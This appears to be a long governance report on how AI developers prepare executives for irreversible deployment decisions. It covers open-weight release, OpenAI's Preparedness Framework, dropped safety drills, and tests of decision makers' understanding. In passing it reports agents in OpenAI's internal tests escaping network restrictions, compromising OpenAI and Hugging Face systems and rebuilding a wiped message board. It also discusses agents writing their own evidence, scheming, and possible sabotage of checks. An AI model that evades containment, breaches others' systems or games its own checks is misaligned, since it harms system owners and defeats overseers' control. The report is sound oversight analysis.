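# Preparing people to make irreversible decisions about deploying advanced AI

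## Which deployment decisions cannot be undone

A decision to release or run an AI system is irreversible if withdrawing the system later would not undo the decision's main consequences. At the companies that build the most capable systems, a small number of people make these decisions. Preparing them means teaching them what they must understand about a system and its risks, training their judgement under uncertainty, rehearsing the decision with them, and settling in advance who decides and who is accountable. Spaceflight, nuclear power and missile forces have prepared people for hazardous decisions for decades, but AI developers publish little about how they prepare theirs. Many AI deployments are easy to stop, so preparation has to start by identifying those that are not.

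### Kinds of deployment

An AI model processes its input using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has tuned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. An AI system is the model together with what surrounds it, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and links to other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deploying a system as putting it into operational use.

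A company can deploy an AI system without releasing it to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that the system is available only within the company. It differs from development because the system is already doing real work. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), some models are deployed internally first and released to the public later, while others stay internal for their whole lifetime.

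A developer that releases a model outside the company can host it, keeping the weights private and letting customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because the training code and data stay private. A staged release opens a model to progressively larger groups, such as a few testers, then selected customers, then everyone. It matters a great deal whether the last stage is a hosted service or publication of the weights.

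### Degrees of reversibility

Economists often illustrate irreversible choices with the example of a forest cleared for farmland. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, treats the clearing as final but notes that real cases have "many gradations of irreversibility". A second forest may grow back that looks much like the first but has a different ecology. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, likewise counts a loss as irreparable when a remedy exists but is inadequate.

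A developer may be able to withdraw an AI system in an afternoon but never repair what it has already done. The comparison below covers four common decisions. Its speeds are inferred from how each arrangement works, not measured.

| Decision | What the developer can withdraw | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The download page, if the hosting site cooperates | Too late after the first downloads | Every copy, and whatever people make of it |
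| Opening a hosted model to the public | Access, for one user or for all | As fast as a change to the service, once somebody sees the need | What users have already obtained |
| Giving agents access to outside systems | The agents' passwords, tools and running processes | Fast for a known problem, weeks for one that nobody has understood | Changes in systems that belong to others |
| Running a model internally | The model and all its permissions | At once in principle | Code, research and later models that it helped to make |

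Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a deployment decision that cannot be undone. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses all these controls over each copy that somebody downloads. The new holder can strip out the safety training, build the model into an agent and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this with deterring many casual misusers, but a determined one will look for a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but cannot make anyone install it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk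 Management*, describe guidance under which a developer that finds a risk unacceptable should add safeguards, halt deployment or recall the model, but weights that others have downloaded cannot be recalled.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line of irreversibility at the point where the public can download the weights. That is the biggest irreversible step, but offering a hosted model also has effects that can't be undone. Someone who has used the model to write malicious software keeps that software even if the model is withdrawn. Other developers can also train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, which can spread a closed model's abilities without anyone copying its weights. Thieves might also steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case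 up to December 2025, but warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. The operator can stop the agent, but the messages it has sent and the files it has altered are in other people's systems. Repair depends on those people, who first have to learn that something happened, and that can take weeks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only in a July audit. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had used to communicate, but the agents built a new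 one within days of the tests restarting.

Those agents were running in internal tests, so the case is also evidence against assuming that an internal model is contained. Kwon and Casper give reasons to doubt that internal deployment is the easiest of the four to reverse, even though the developer has the only copy and employs the users. Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and let them write code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Switching off such a model does not remove the code it wrote or undo its influence on the next model. Much of that can probably be repaired, though repairs get harder as more work builds on it. But there may be no release date to prompt a check, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that a company with no procedure for finding dangerous abilities before internal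 use will discover faults mostly after something has failed.

### Why irreversibility changes the choice

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) is the standard economic treatment of irreversible decisions. An owner who preserves a piece of land this year can still develop it next year, but an owner who develops it cannot go back. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and the decision maker can learn by waiting.

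Suppose that releasing a system has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000, in a unit that counts harm to outsiders as well as to the company. Waiting loses 10 but allows a test that catches the bad case 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds the bad case, the company cancels the release and loses only the 10.

- Release now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = **+45**
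- Wait and test: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.20 × 1,000 − 10 = **+75**

Waiting for the test is better than releasing now by 30. The test averts a loss of 1,000 in 4 per cent of cases, so its information is worth 40, which is the quasi-option value, and the company pays 10 for it. Releasing now also has a positive expected value, so a company that checked only that would release without waiting.

Now let the company recall the system, and suppose that a recall would hold the loss to 100.

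- Release now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = **+90**
- Wait and test: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 − 10 = **+84**

The odds, the test and the loss from delay are unchanged, but deploying without waiting for the test is now the better choice, because the test prevents a loss of only 4 on average while the delay causes a loss of 10. Waiting is better only when the bad case would cause a loss of more than 250. In a real case, the 5 per cent chance of the bad case would be the least certain number, but a rough estimate can be enough. With a loss of 1,000, waiting is better whenever that chance is above 1.25 per cent.

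An irreversible release can still be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend Arrow and Fisher against the reading that it is always wrong. Going ahead at once is correct if the benefits are large enough or the test is poor enough. They warn against comparing today's expected values as if the choice were now or never, because this biases the decision towards acting.

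The example leaves out rivals, among other things. In *Option Exercise Games*, a theoretical study of investment, competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, and firms invest at barely positive returns. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system while the company tests its own, the test prevents no harm. With the numbers above, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of such a release exceeds three in four, and the threshold is lower if the delay also reduces the company's gain. This argument has merit, but it is also very convenient for developers, since each can make it about all the others.

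The arithmetic also assumes that someone will act on a bad test result. If the company would release the system whatever the test found, waiting is worth only +35, which is worse than releasing at once. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a similar caution from Adner and Levinthal that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if there is a credible right to choose later and a meaningful choice to make. The 40 is perhaps the most useful number in the example for preparing decision makers, because all of it depends on people being willing to cancel a release after months of work on it.

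A test that wrongly stopped a third of the good systems would make waiting slightly worse than immediate release. Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where warming continues while governments wait for better science.

Some dangers become apparent only through use. Fisher and Hanemann describe a similar problem in offshore oil, where a company has to drill to find out what is there. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but ask how much is needed to get the information. A few exploratory wells may be enough. Staged release rests on the same reasoning, and *Regulating Transformative Technologies* supports it with a formal model in which society learns about risks over time and the best pace of adoption is gradual. The reasoning holds as long as each stage is small and can be shut down. It does not justify publishing a model's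 weights to "see what happens", because that is a large release that cannot be reversed.

### The people involved

Companies organise the decision differently, but the main roles are fairly similar. Evaluators inside the company test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An advisory group, typically of senior safety, security and policy staff, reads their results and makes a recommendation. Executives decide, and one of them may be the decision owner, the named person accountable for the decision. The board oversees the executives. Outside groups, such as independent testing organisations and government institutes, examine some of the evidence.

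These people differ most in their power to stop a release. Stop authority is the power to halt a deployment without first persuading someone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators can look and warn but do not have this authority. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies make decisions about internal deployment than about public releases, and that some researchers suspect internal deployment decisions often have no formal governance at all.

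Years in one of these roles do not prepare a person well for irreversible decisions. People in them get plenty of practice at smaller decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that a release follows potentially hundreds of these. Irreversible decisions are rare, and the people who make them may wait a long time for the result or never learn it. Harm from downloaded weights can happen years later, on a computer the developer cannot see. A fault in an internal model may surface in its successor. When a company cancels a release, nobody finds out whether the danger was real. In the example, an executive who skipped the test and released at once would see a good result nineteen times in twenty, even though the test was worth four times its price.

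## What AI developers disclose about preparing their decision makers

If years on the job do not prepare people for irreversible decisions, their employers have to prepare them deliberately. AI developers publish little that shows whether they do. The main public documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set their own rules for which safeguards a model's capabilities require before they develop it further or deploy it. OpenAI's framework is a useful starting point because the company has published a full decision procedure and once promised regular drills.

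### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports on it, and the board can reverse the decision.

Under OpenAI's rules, only the chief executive (or the person designated) and the board can stop a release. The chief executive appoints the advisory group's members and chair, may reject its advice, and may decide without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

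The framework does not require the committee to review the case before release, so the board has the least power over decisions that cannot be reversed. The framework also covers publishing a model's weights, and a board that reviews such a release a week later can undo very little of it.

Under the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would consult its board on appointments to the advisory group, send it the relevant documents without being asked, and give it a monthly report on risks. The 2025 version contains none of these provisions. Losing the monthly report probably harms preparation most, because directors who read it every month would already have known something about the model when they faced a difficult launch.

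The 2025 procedure also covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if those agents are a substantial advance in capability. So the suspicion that companies often have no formal governance for internal deployment doesn't fully apply to OpenAI, at least on paper.

This procedure may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was coming. Much of the existing framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to Astra, the first model the company placed at its highest level of cybersecurity risk. No new version appeared to be public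 by mid-November 2026.

### One release, step by step

Suppose that OpenAI wants to release a model that might help people to make biological weapons. Under the 2025 framework the decision would go through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compare the results with levels they set in advance. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The advisory group decides whether the model has reached the "High" level, which for biology means giving meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. If the evidence is too thin, the group can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts.
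3. If the model is at that level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways in which the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes other conditions, such as a release to fewer people.
5. The chief executive decides, and in approving the release accepts the remaining risk.
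6. The board committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

Much of this depends on judgement. At step 2 the group makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It must allow for the possibility that the model can do more than tests show, since OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. At step 4 the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

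The framework lists no qualifications for the people who make these difficult decisions. It also describes no induction for new members of the advisory group, although they serve one-year terms. Executives may reappoint members to keep "continuity of knowledge and experience", which is the closest the framework comes to addressing how experienced its advisers should be. It has no similar provision for the chief executive, anyone who stands in for the chief executive, or the board committee.

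The 2023 version included two worked scenarios, which might have served as training material, but the 2025 version has none. In the first scenario, evaluators find that a newly trained model is dangerously persuasive. In the second, they discover a better way of prompting models and forecast that the next model will reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity within six months. That forecast goes to the advisory group by an emergency route. In both scenarios, the group accepts the evidence, the executives agree with the group, and the board does not overrule them. The scenarios clearly illustrate the procedure when everyone agrees, but they don't help a chief executive who wants to release a model against advice, or a board that has to decide whether to reverse the chief executive's decision.

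### The other developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares what twelve companies commit to in writing. It scores each company's framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that the company never mentions scores 0 per cent, and one that it meets to the highest standard scores 100. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". One of the four equally weighted areas is risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks the decision and what outsiders learn about it. One researcher scored governance for all twelve companies, and two others reviewed the scores.

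| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Executive responsible for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | 34% | 49% | Described in detail |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | None credited |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | None credited |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | None credited |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Related role mentioned |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | None credited |

Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most of the frameworks who makes the final decision or who can veto it. OpenAI's framework is clearer than most about this. Google DeepMind and Meta scored among the lowest on governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which in-house staff independently check whether the company follows its own rules.

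Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the highest governance score. The comparison used version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, before going ahead. Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026, so neither the score nor this description can be assumed to apply to its current arrangements.

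Low scores on governance are harder to excuse than low scores elsewhere, because assigning a decision to a named person needs no scientific advance. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had already published on each criterion. It would score 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20. It would score only 39 per cent on analysing risks, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do that part well.

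The rankings call for some caution. The scorers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the company ranked third overall. Results also depend heavily on what a study counts. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas other assessments also count things such as published safety research.

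A score for a company's written procedures doesn't measure the skill of the people who use them. Suppose two companies have identical rules that require the chief executive to read an evaluation report before approving a release. One chief executive asks how hard the testers tried to bring out the dangerous ability, and sends the report back when the answer is unsatisfactory. The other reads the summary and signs. Both companies would get the same score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, noting that a company could score well for having capability thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model. A company with a poor score may also have able people and bad paperwork.

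### Training and drills

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to hold safety drills to build "muscle memory" for emergencies it could foresee. The advisory group would call for the drills, with at least one recommended each year, and the Preparedness team, which ran the risk evaluations, would manage them. OpenAI also wanted to learn how well its response would hold up under pressure from its own business and culture. That was a good aim, because commercial pressure might make people unwilling to cancel a release.

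OpenAI dropped its promise to hold safety drills after sixteen months. In the list of changes at the back of the 2025 version, it wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of "continuously red-teaming" its safeguards, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. OpenAI does not commit to drills anywhere else in the document, and does not say in either version whether it ever held one.

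OpenAI's reason is partly convincing. A drill happens once a year, while safeguards change with every model, and constant testing can catch a filter that stopped working last week. But this kind of red-teaming tests the safeguards, not the people who make the decisions. A red team can discover that a model will explain how to make a pathogen. A company that replaces drills with red-teaming would not learn whether its advisory group could meet the evening of that discovery, whether the group's chair would recommend a halt on incomplete evidence, or whether the chief executive would accept the recommendation two days before a launch.

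In the same framework, OpenAI suggests studies for cases where humans must respond to alarms about an AI agent's behaviour. These would establish that people with the right expertise understand the alarms and act before significant harm occurs. The framework includes no similar study of the advisory group, though one seems feasible, with a mock Capabilities Report in place of the alarm.

The 2025 version keeps the emergency route, which OpenAI calls the fast track. If a severe risk develops quickly, the advisory group can process a report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with the executives. The framework sets no deadline for this procedure and does not require anyone to practise it. Some of these people may therefore use it for the first time in a real emergency.

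OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* adds little. The company published it in May 2026, mainly to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It mentions "regular training" for employees and contractors, but the phrase appears in a table of security measures, under insider threats, next to staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity, so it probably means security training. That training could include executives, but nothing suggests that it teaches anybody how to decide on a release. For deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers back to the 2025 procedure. The company also has a response plan for AI safety incidents, under which it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" after an investigation, so these retrospectives are optional.

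OpenAI has since worked on the evidence that decision makers receive. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and reward. The long-term goal is a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI is working on a framework to make this standard practice. Better documents should help, but a long technical argument is also harder for people to check for mistakes.

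Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a more direct commitment to rehearsal than OpenAI's 2025 framework. Anthropic said it would run exercises for incidents such as a theft of model weights, a severe failure of a deployed model's safeguards, or having to pause training. An exercise on pausing training comes close to rehearsing a go/no-go decision, the formal choice to proceed, proceed with limits, delay or stop. The example of OpenAI's drills suggests that such a commitment may not carry over to the next version of a policy.

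### Not disclosed or not done

A company could rehearse its executives every month without disclosing it. It might not want outsiders to read a scenario built around its weakest point. Stelling and colleagues also point out that detailed public commitments can expose a company to legal liability. Companies also sometimes fail to do what they have publicly committed to. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

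A developer's silence about rehearsals is still some evidence that it does not hold them. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 100 developers hold rehearsals for their decision makers, and that 30 of those 50 would mention it somewhere. That leaves 70 silent developers, of which 20 hold rehearsals, so the chance that a silent developer holds them is about 29 per cent, rather than 50. The result depends on how readily developers disclose rehearsals. If they nearly always kept them private, an outsider could infer almost nothing from silence.

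OpenAI, by contrast, announced that drills had become a lower priority. This is much stronger evidence than silence that the company holds fewer drills or none, though some teams may have continued them, perhaps under another name.

Internal records could settle most of this. A dated attendance list would show that an exercise took place and whether the chief executive attended or sent a deputy. The scenario would show whether participants had to make a hard choice or merely follow the procedure. Notes from the debrief, together with a rule the company then changed, would be good evidence that somebody took the exercise seriously. To establish that training does not happen, an investigator would need people who would certainly have attended, such as past members of the advisory group, to confirm separately that they never did. None of this would prove that the training works, which would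 require comparing people's decisions with and without it.

Outsiders are getting closer to such records at OpenAI, though for other purposes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see models still in training, source code and technical documentation, and talk to the responsible researchers and engineers. This gives them valuable access to the evidence behind a decision, but the announced scope does not include how the executives who make the decision are prepared for it.

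The assessors may not hear about this preparation informally either. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements on what they learn informally. A simple improvement would be to let one assessor interview the advisory group and watch an exercise.

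Court cases might reveal more. California sued OpenAI in the same week, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The allegation is untested and does not mention drills. But if the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand minutes, calendars and training records, and question meeting attendees under oath.

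## Setting out what a decision maker must understand

An executive can read all of an accurate safety case or system card (a developer's published summary of a system's tests, intended uses and limits) and approve the system without understanding what they have read. A company that wants to prepare its decision makers therefore needs a way to check what they have understood. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision makers write down what they do and don't understand, and then take tests on it.

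### Documents without understanding

In British nuclear regulation, a safety case is meant to show that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks. A good one used to be fair evidence of this, because nobody could write it without working through the system. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, raises the possibility that the struggle of writing is what makes a case good and informs decision makers.

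Safety cases can run to several hundred pages, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), and an executive with two days before a launch will probably read the summary. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that readers may then mistake familiarity for understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they know how a complicated thing works until they have to explain it step by step.

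When AI drafts the safety case, the human writers may not understand it either. Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on AI-assisted programming, where people can produce working software faster than they learn how it works. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments. Eight described a study of how well this worked, but none showed that it did. Some researchers tested models on notation that online manuals explain. Others asked models to reproduce small published examples, which the models may have seen in training.

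Those studies are from May 2025 or earlier, and a current model would probably write a much better argument. But Graydon and Lehman also object that the thinking is the hard part of a safety case, and that supervising a machine's draft is a different task from writing one. Nobody knows how well people supervise such drafts. Better models could make their supervision worse, because a fluent draft gives its reader fewer reasons to stop and think.

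A coding agent can also write the evidence about itself, including the tests that its software change passes and the description that the reviewer reads. Barrett and colleagues suggest that nothing the agent wrote should count as evidence until somebody has verified it independently, and that a checking tool the agent helped to build should not count as an independent check. They also suggest that reviewers first read a change without seeing the agent's explanation of it.

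### Four things to understand

The method uses two documents. Experts write the first, the Understanding Basis, which justifies why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. It contains the safety case and four further analyses:

- whether the argument holds together, including under attack
- how firmly the evidence supports it
- which simplifications it relies on, and whether they are "true enough" for this decision
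- whether it agrees with what people outside the project know, and if not, why not

The experts also look for a case that is coherent only because somebody left out the awkward facts or smoothed over a colleague's dissent.

The decision maker writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. In it, they claim to understand four things well enough to make the decision, and support that claim for each. The first is the safety justification, which is the argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy. The second is the system in context, which includes the system itself, where it will run, what it can reach and who supervises it. The third is the decision, which covers what the deployment is for and what follows if the choice is wrong. The fourth is the framing, meaning why the company is making this decision and not a different one.

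A company that wants to produce software faster could train its engineers, outsource the work, buy better tools or use an AI agent. An executive who knows everything about the agent may still be answering the wrong question, so Barrett and colleagues treat sound framing as a requirement that a good grasp of the rest can't make up for. Framing matters particularly for irreversible decisions. An executive asked whether a model is safe enough for an open-weight release should also be able to say why the company isn't hosting it instead.

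### Five abilities and their tests

The decision maker has to show five abilities for each of the four. The tests below come from the trial of the method and concern the system in context.

| Ability | What the decision maker can do | Example of a test | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | With the safety case closed, work out how the system could cause harm | The answer matches the experts' account, or the decision maker can defend the difference |
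| Explain | Put the argument in their own words | Explain the system without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions | The listener can restate the dangers and the controls |
| Predict | Say what would follow if something changed | Predict the effect of six changes kept secret until the test, such as halving the number of reviewers | At least five answers are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find weaknesses | Look for errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis | The decision maker finds and explains all of them |
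| Revise | Say how the case or the decision would have to change | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation | Each condition is concrete, measurable and important |

A test that uses questions an expert has kept secret is much harder to fake than one that asks for an explanation, which an executive can memorise. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be particularly important.

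Another test is to have the decision maker defend the case without automated help. Someone who prepared with an AI assistant may sound well informed only while they can use it. In a third test, the decision maker receives a plausible machine-written argument with a logical flaw, such as this invented one: "The agent failed to leave its test environment in 200 attempts, so it cannot leave the live one." A decision maker who understands the system would ask whether the agent had the same tools and permissions in both places.

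The decision maker also spends 90 minutes looking for objections that nobody has recorded, again without automated help. They use a technique from hazard studies in engineering, going through the system with a fixed list of prompts, such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed", and asking how each prompt might apply to each part. Finding two new and credible objections is enough to pass.

### Direct grasp and justified trust

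No executive can reconstruct every argument in a long safety case, so the statement marks each item as either direct grasp or "warranted deference", Barrett and colleagues' term for justified trust in somebody else's understanding. Direct grasp means the decision maker can reconstruct and defend that part of the case. A decision maker who defers on a part can't do this, but knows what the part is for and can say why they trust the people who produced it.

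A good justification for trusting the security team would state what the team tested, whether it was free to report bad news, and what would happen if it were wrong. Saying only that "the security team looked at it" is not a justification. A chief executive may also trust a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify such a chain of trust. As one test, they ask what the decision maker would do on discovering that the trusted team hadn't understood the risk either.

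Trust in a colleague does not transfer easily to an AI system. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives four reasons. An employer can question or discipline a colleague who approves a change, but when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the company assigns responsibility. People work at a speed that reviewers can follow. Outsiders have to deceive a colleague to influence them, but can steer an agent by planting text in something it reads. People say "I don't know", while AI systems write in a similarly confident tone whether or not they have good grounds. Dykstra does not claim that relying on people is safe. A decision maker who relies on an AI-written analysis should be able to say who checked it and how.

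The statement ends with a list of what the decision maker does not understand. For each item, the decision maker notes how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on it. If it doesn't, the gap is harmless and recording it is enough. Otherwise the decision maker must close the gap, justify trusting somebody else, or not decide. They also record any unease they can't yet explain, and then look for its cause.

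### An invented statement

Suppose that an AI developer wants its new coding agent to change the software that trains the company's models. The head of engineering has to approve this, and writes:

> I am deciding whether the agent may change our training software for the next three months. A hidden fault could weaken the safety training of our next model and remain after the agent is gone, so I am treating this as hard to reverse. We could instead confine the agent to office tools, which would save about a third as much time. The agent could do harm by mistake or on purpose. Automated checks run on every change, and then an engineer reviews it. I can explain both safeguards without notes and say what we would lose if either stopped working. I rely on the security team's claim that the agent cannot tamper with the checks. I do not know how often our reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage.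 I do not yet understand enough to approve this.

The register has three entries:

| What I do not understand | How well I grasp it | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model turns a request into code | Its role only | No. The controls examine the code, whatever produced it. | Harmless gap. No action. |
| How the permission system keeps the agent away from the checks | Its role only | Yes | Justified trust. A team that did not build the system spent two weeks attacking it. Its leader showed me the one way in they found and proved that it is now closed. |
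| How often reviewers catch deliberate sabotage | Not at all | Yes | Do not approve. Nobody has measured this. |

The third gap was easy to miss because the safety case gave a detection rate of 95 per cent, in a paragraph that an AI model had drafted. The head of engineering asked for the original test and found that it covered accidental bugs, which nobody had tried to hide.

Relying on the review team would not close this gap, because the reviewers don't know how many faults they miss either. The company could have staff hide faults in 50 changes and count how many the reviewers find. Even if they found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so the head of engineering should decide beforehand whether that would be good enough. Meanwhile, the company can approve the agent for office tools, a separate decision that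 is easier to reverse.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. A team of four played the experts and the decision makers over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer.

The team began with a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. The safety case was little use to RobotCorp, partly because it relied on oversight by Google that customers do not get with the model. The team also took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million or a single death.

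The team limited the agent to product developers and added controls, including physical limits on the robots that no software could override. It still could not justify deployment, so it changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should keep paying for the controls and evidence that a later deployment would need. Comparing the case with official guidance on disloyal employees exposed further gaps. For example, nobody had considered that the agent might influence staff or help an outsider get in.

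This is reasonable evidence that the method improves a safety case. Writing the statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis themselves. In six of the ten entries in their registers, the decision depended on something they did not fully understand and had not yet resolved. One of these was the origin of the case's main target, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. This was a real gap in the case, which contained no derivation of that number.

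Nobody took the tests, which is the trial's main limitation. The team devised 33 of them and left one, on revising the safety justification, for later. Nobody knows whether a busy executive could pass the tests, whether they are too easy, or whether people who pass make better decisions. Each team member also covered only one of the four things to understand, so no one had to show a grasp of the whole. The decision they ended up with, whether to continue funding, was reversible. The team also sketched how the method might apply to the argument that building superintelligence would cause human extinction, but ran out of time before writing a statement for it.

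### Time and paperwork

Barrett and colleagues give times for only two activities, the 15 minutes of questions and the 90-minute search for objections. If the 33 tests averaged half an hour each, which is a guess, they would take about two working days, on top of the reading. Experts would also have to plant new errors and invent new changes each time, because old ones become known.

Two days is reasonable for a decision that nobody can take back, but too long for every routine update. The work also goes out of date. In the RobotCorp case, any change to the model, its surrounding software or its permissions suspends the agent's right to add code until staff have checked the agent again. A decision maker's understanding needs a similar check, though it could cover only what has changed. A company short of time could test only the items on which the decision depends, starting with prediction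 and planted errors.

The statement could also become a formality, since a human or AI assistant could draft a thoughtful one in minutes, including a few doubts. One of the trial's decision makers worried that a good argument can "produce the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives". Written answers are therefore weak evidence of understanding unless somebody also questions the decision maker in person.

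Decision makers would mark five of the 33 tests themselves, and the project group, which presumably wants its project to go ahead, would mark several more. For an irreversible decision, the examiner should come from outside the project and have no stake in the launch. The company should also record failures. If every executive passes every time and no register ever delays an approval, the exercise has probably become a formality.

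A trial of the tests would not be hard to run. One group of executives could write statements while another spent the same time reading the safety case, and an examiner could count the planted errors each group found. A third group could work from a checklist of common weaknesses, a cheaper aid that Graydon and Lehman suggest as an alternative to AI-written objections. If the checklist worked as well, most companies should use it.

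## How spaceflight, nuclear power and missile forces train their people

Nobody has yet tried Barrett and colleagues' tests of understanding on a working executive, but older professions have tested and drilled people for decades. Shuttle managers decided whether a spacecraft should fly, reactor operators keep a plant safe, and missile officers carry out an order to launch. The shuttle managers' job is the closest to approving an AI release, and they seem to have had the least formal training, at least until the second shuttle was lost in 2003.

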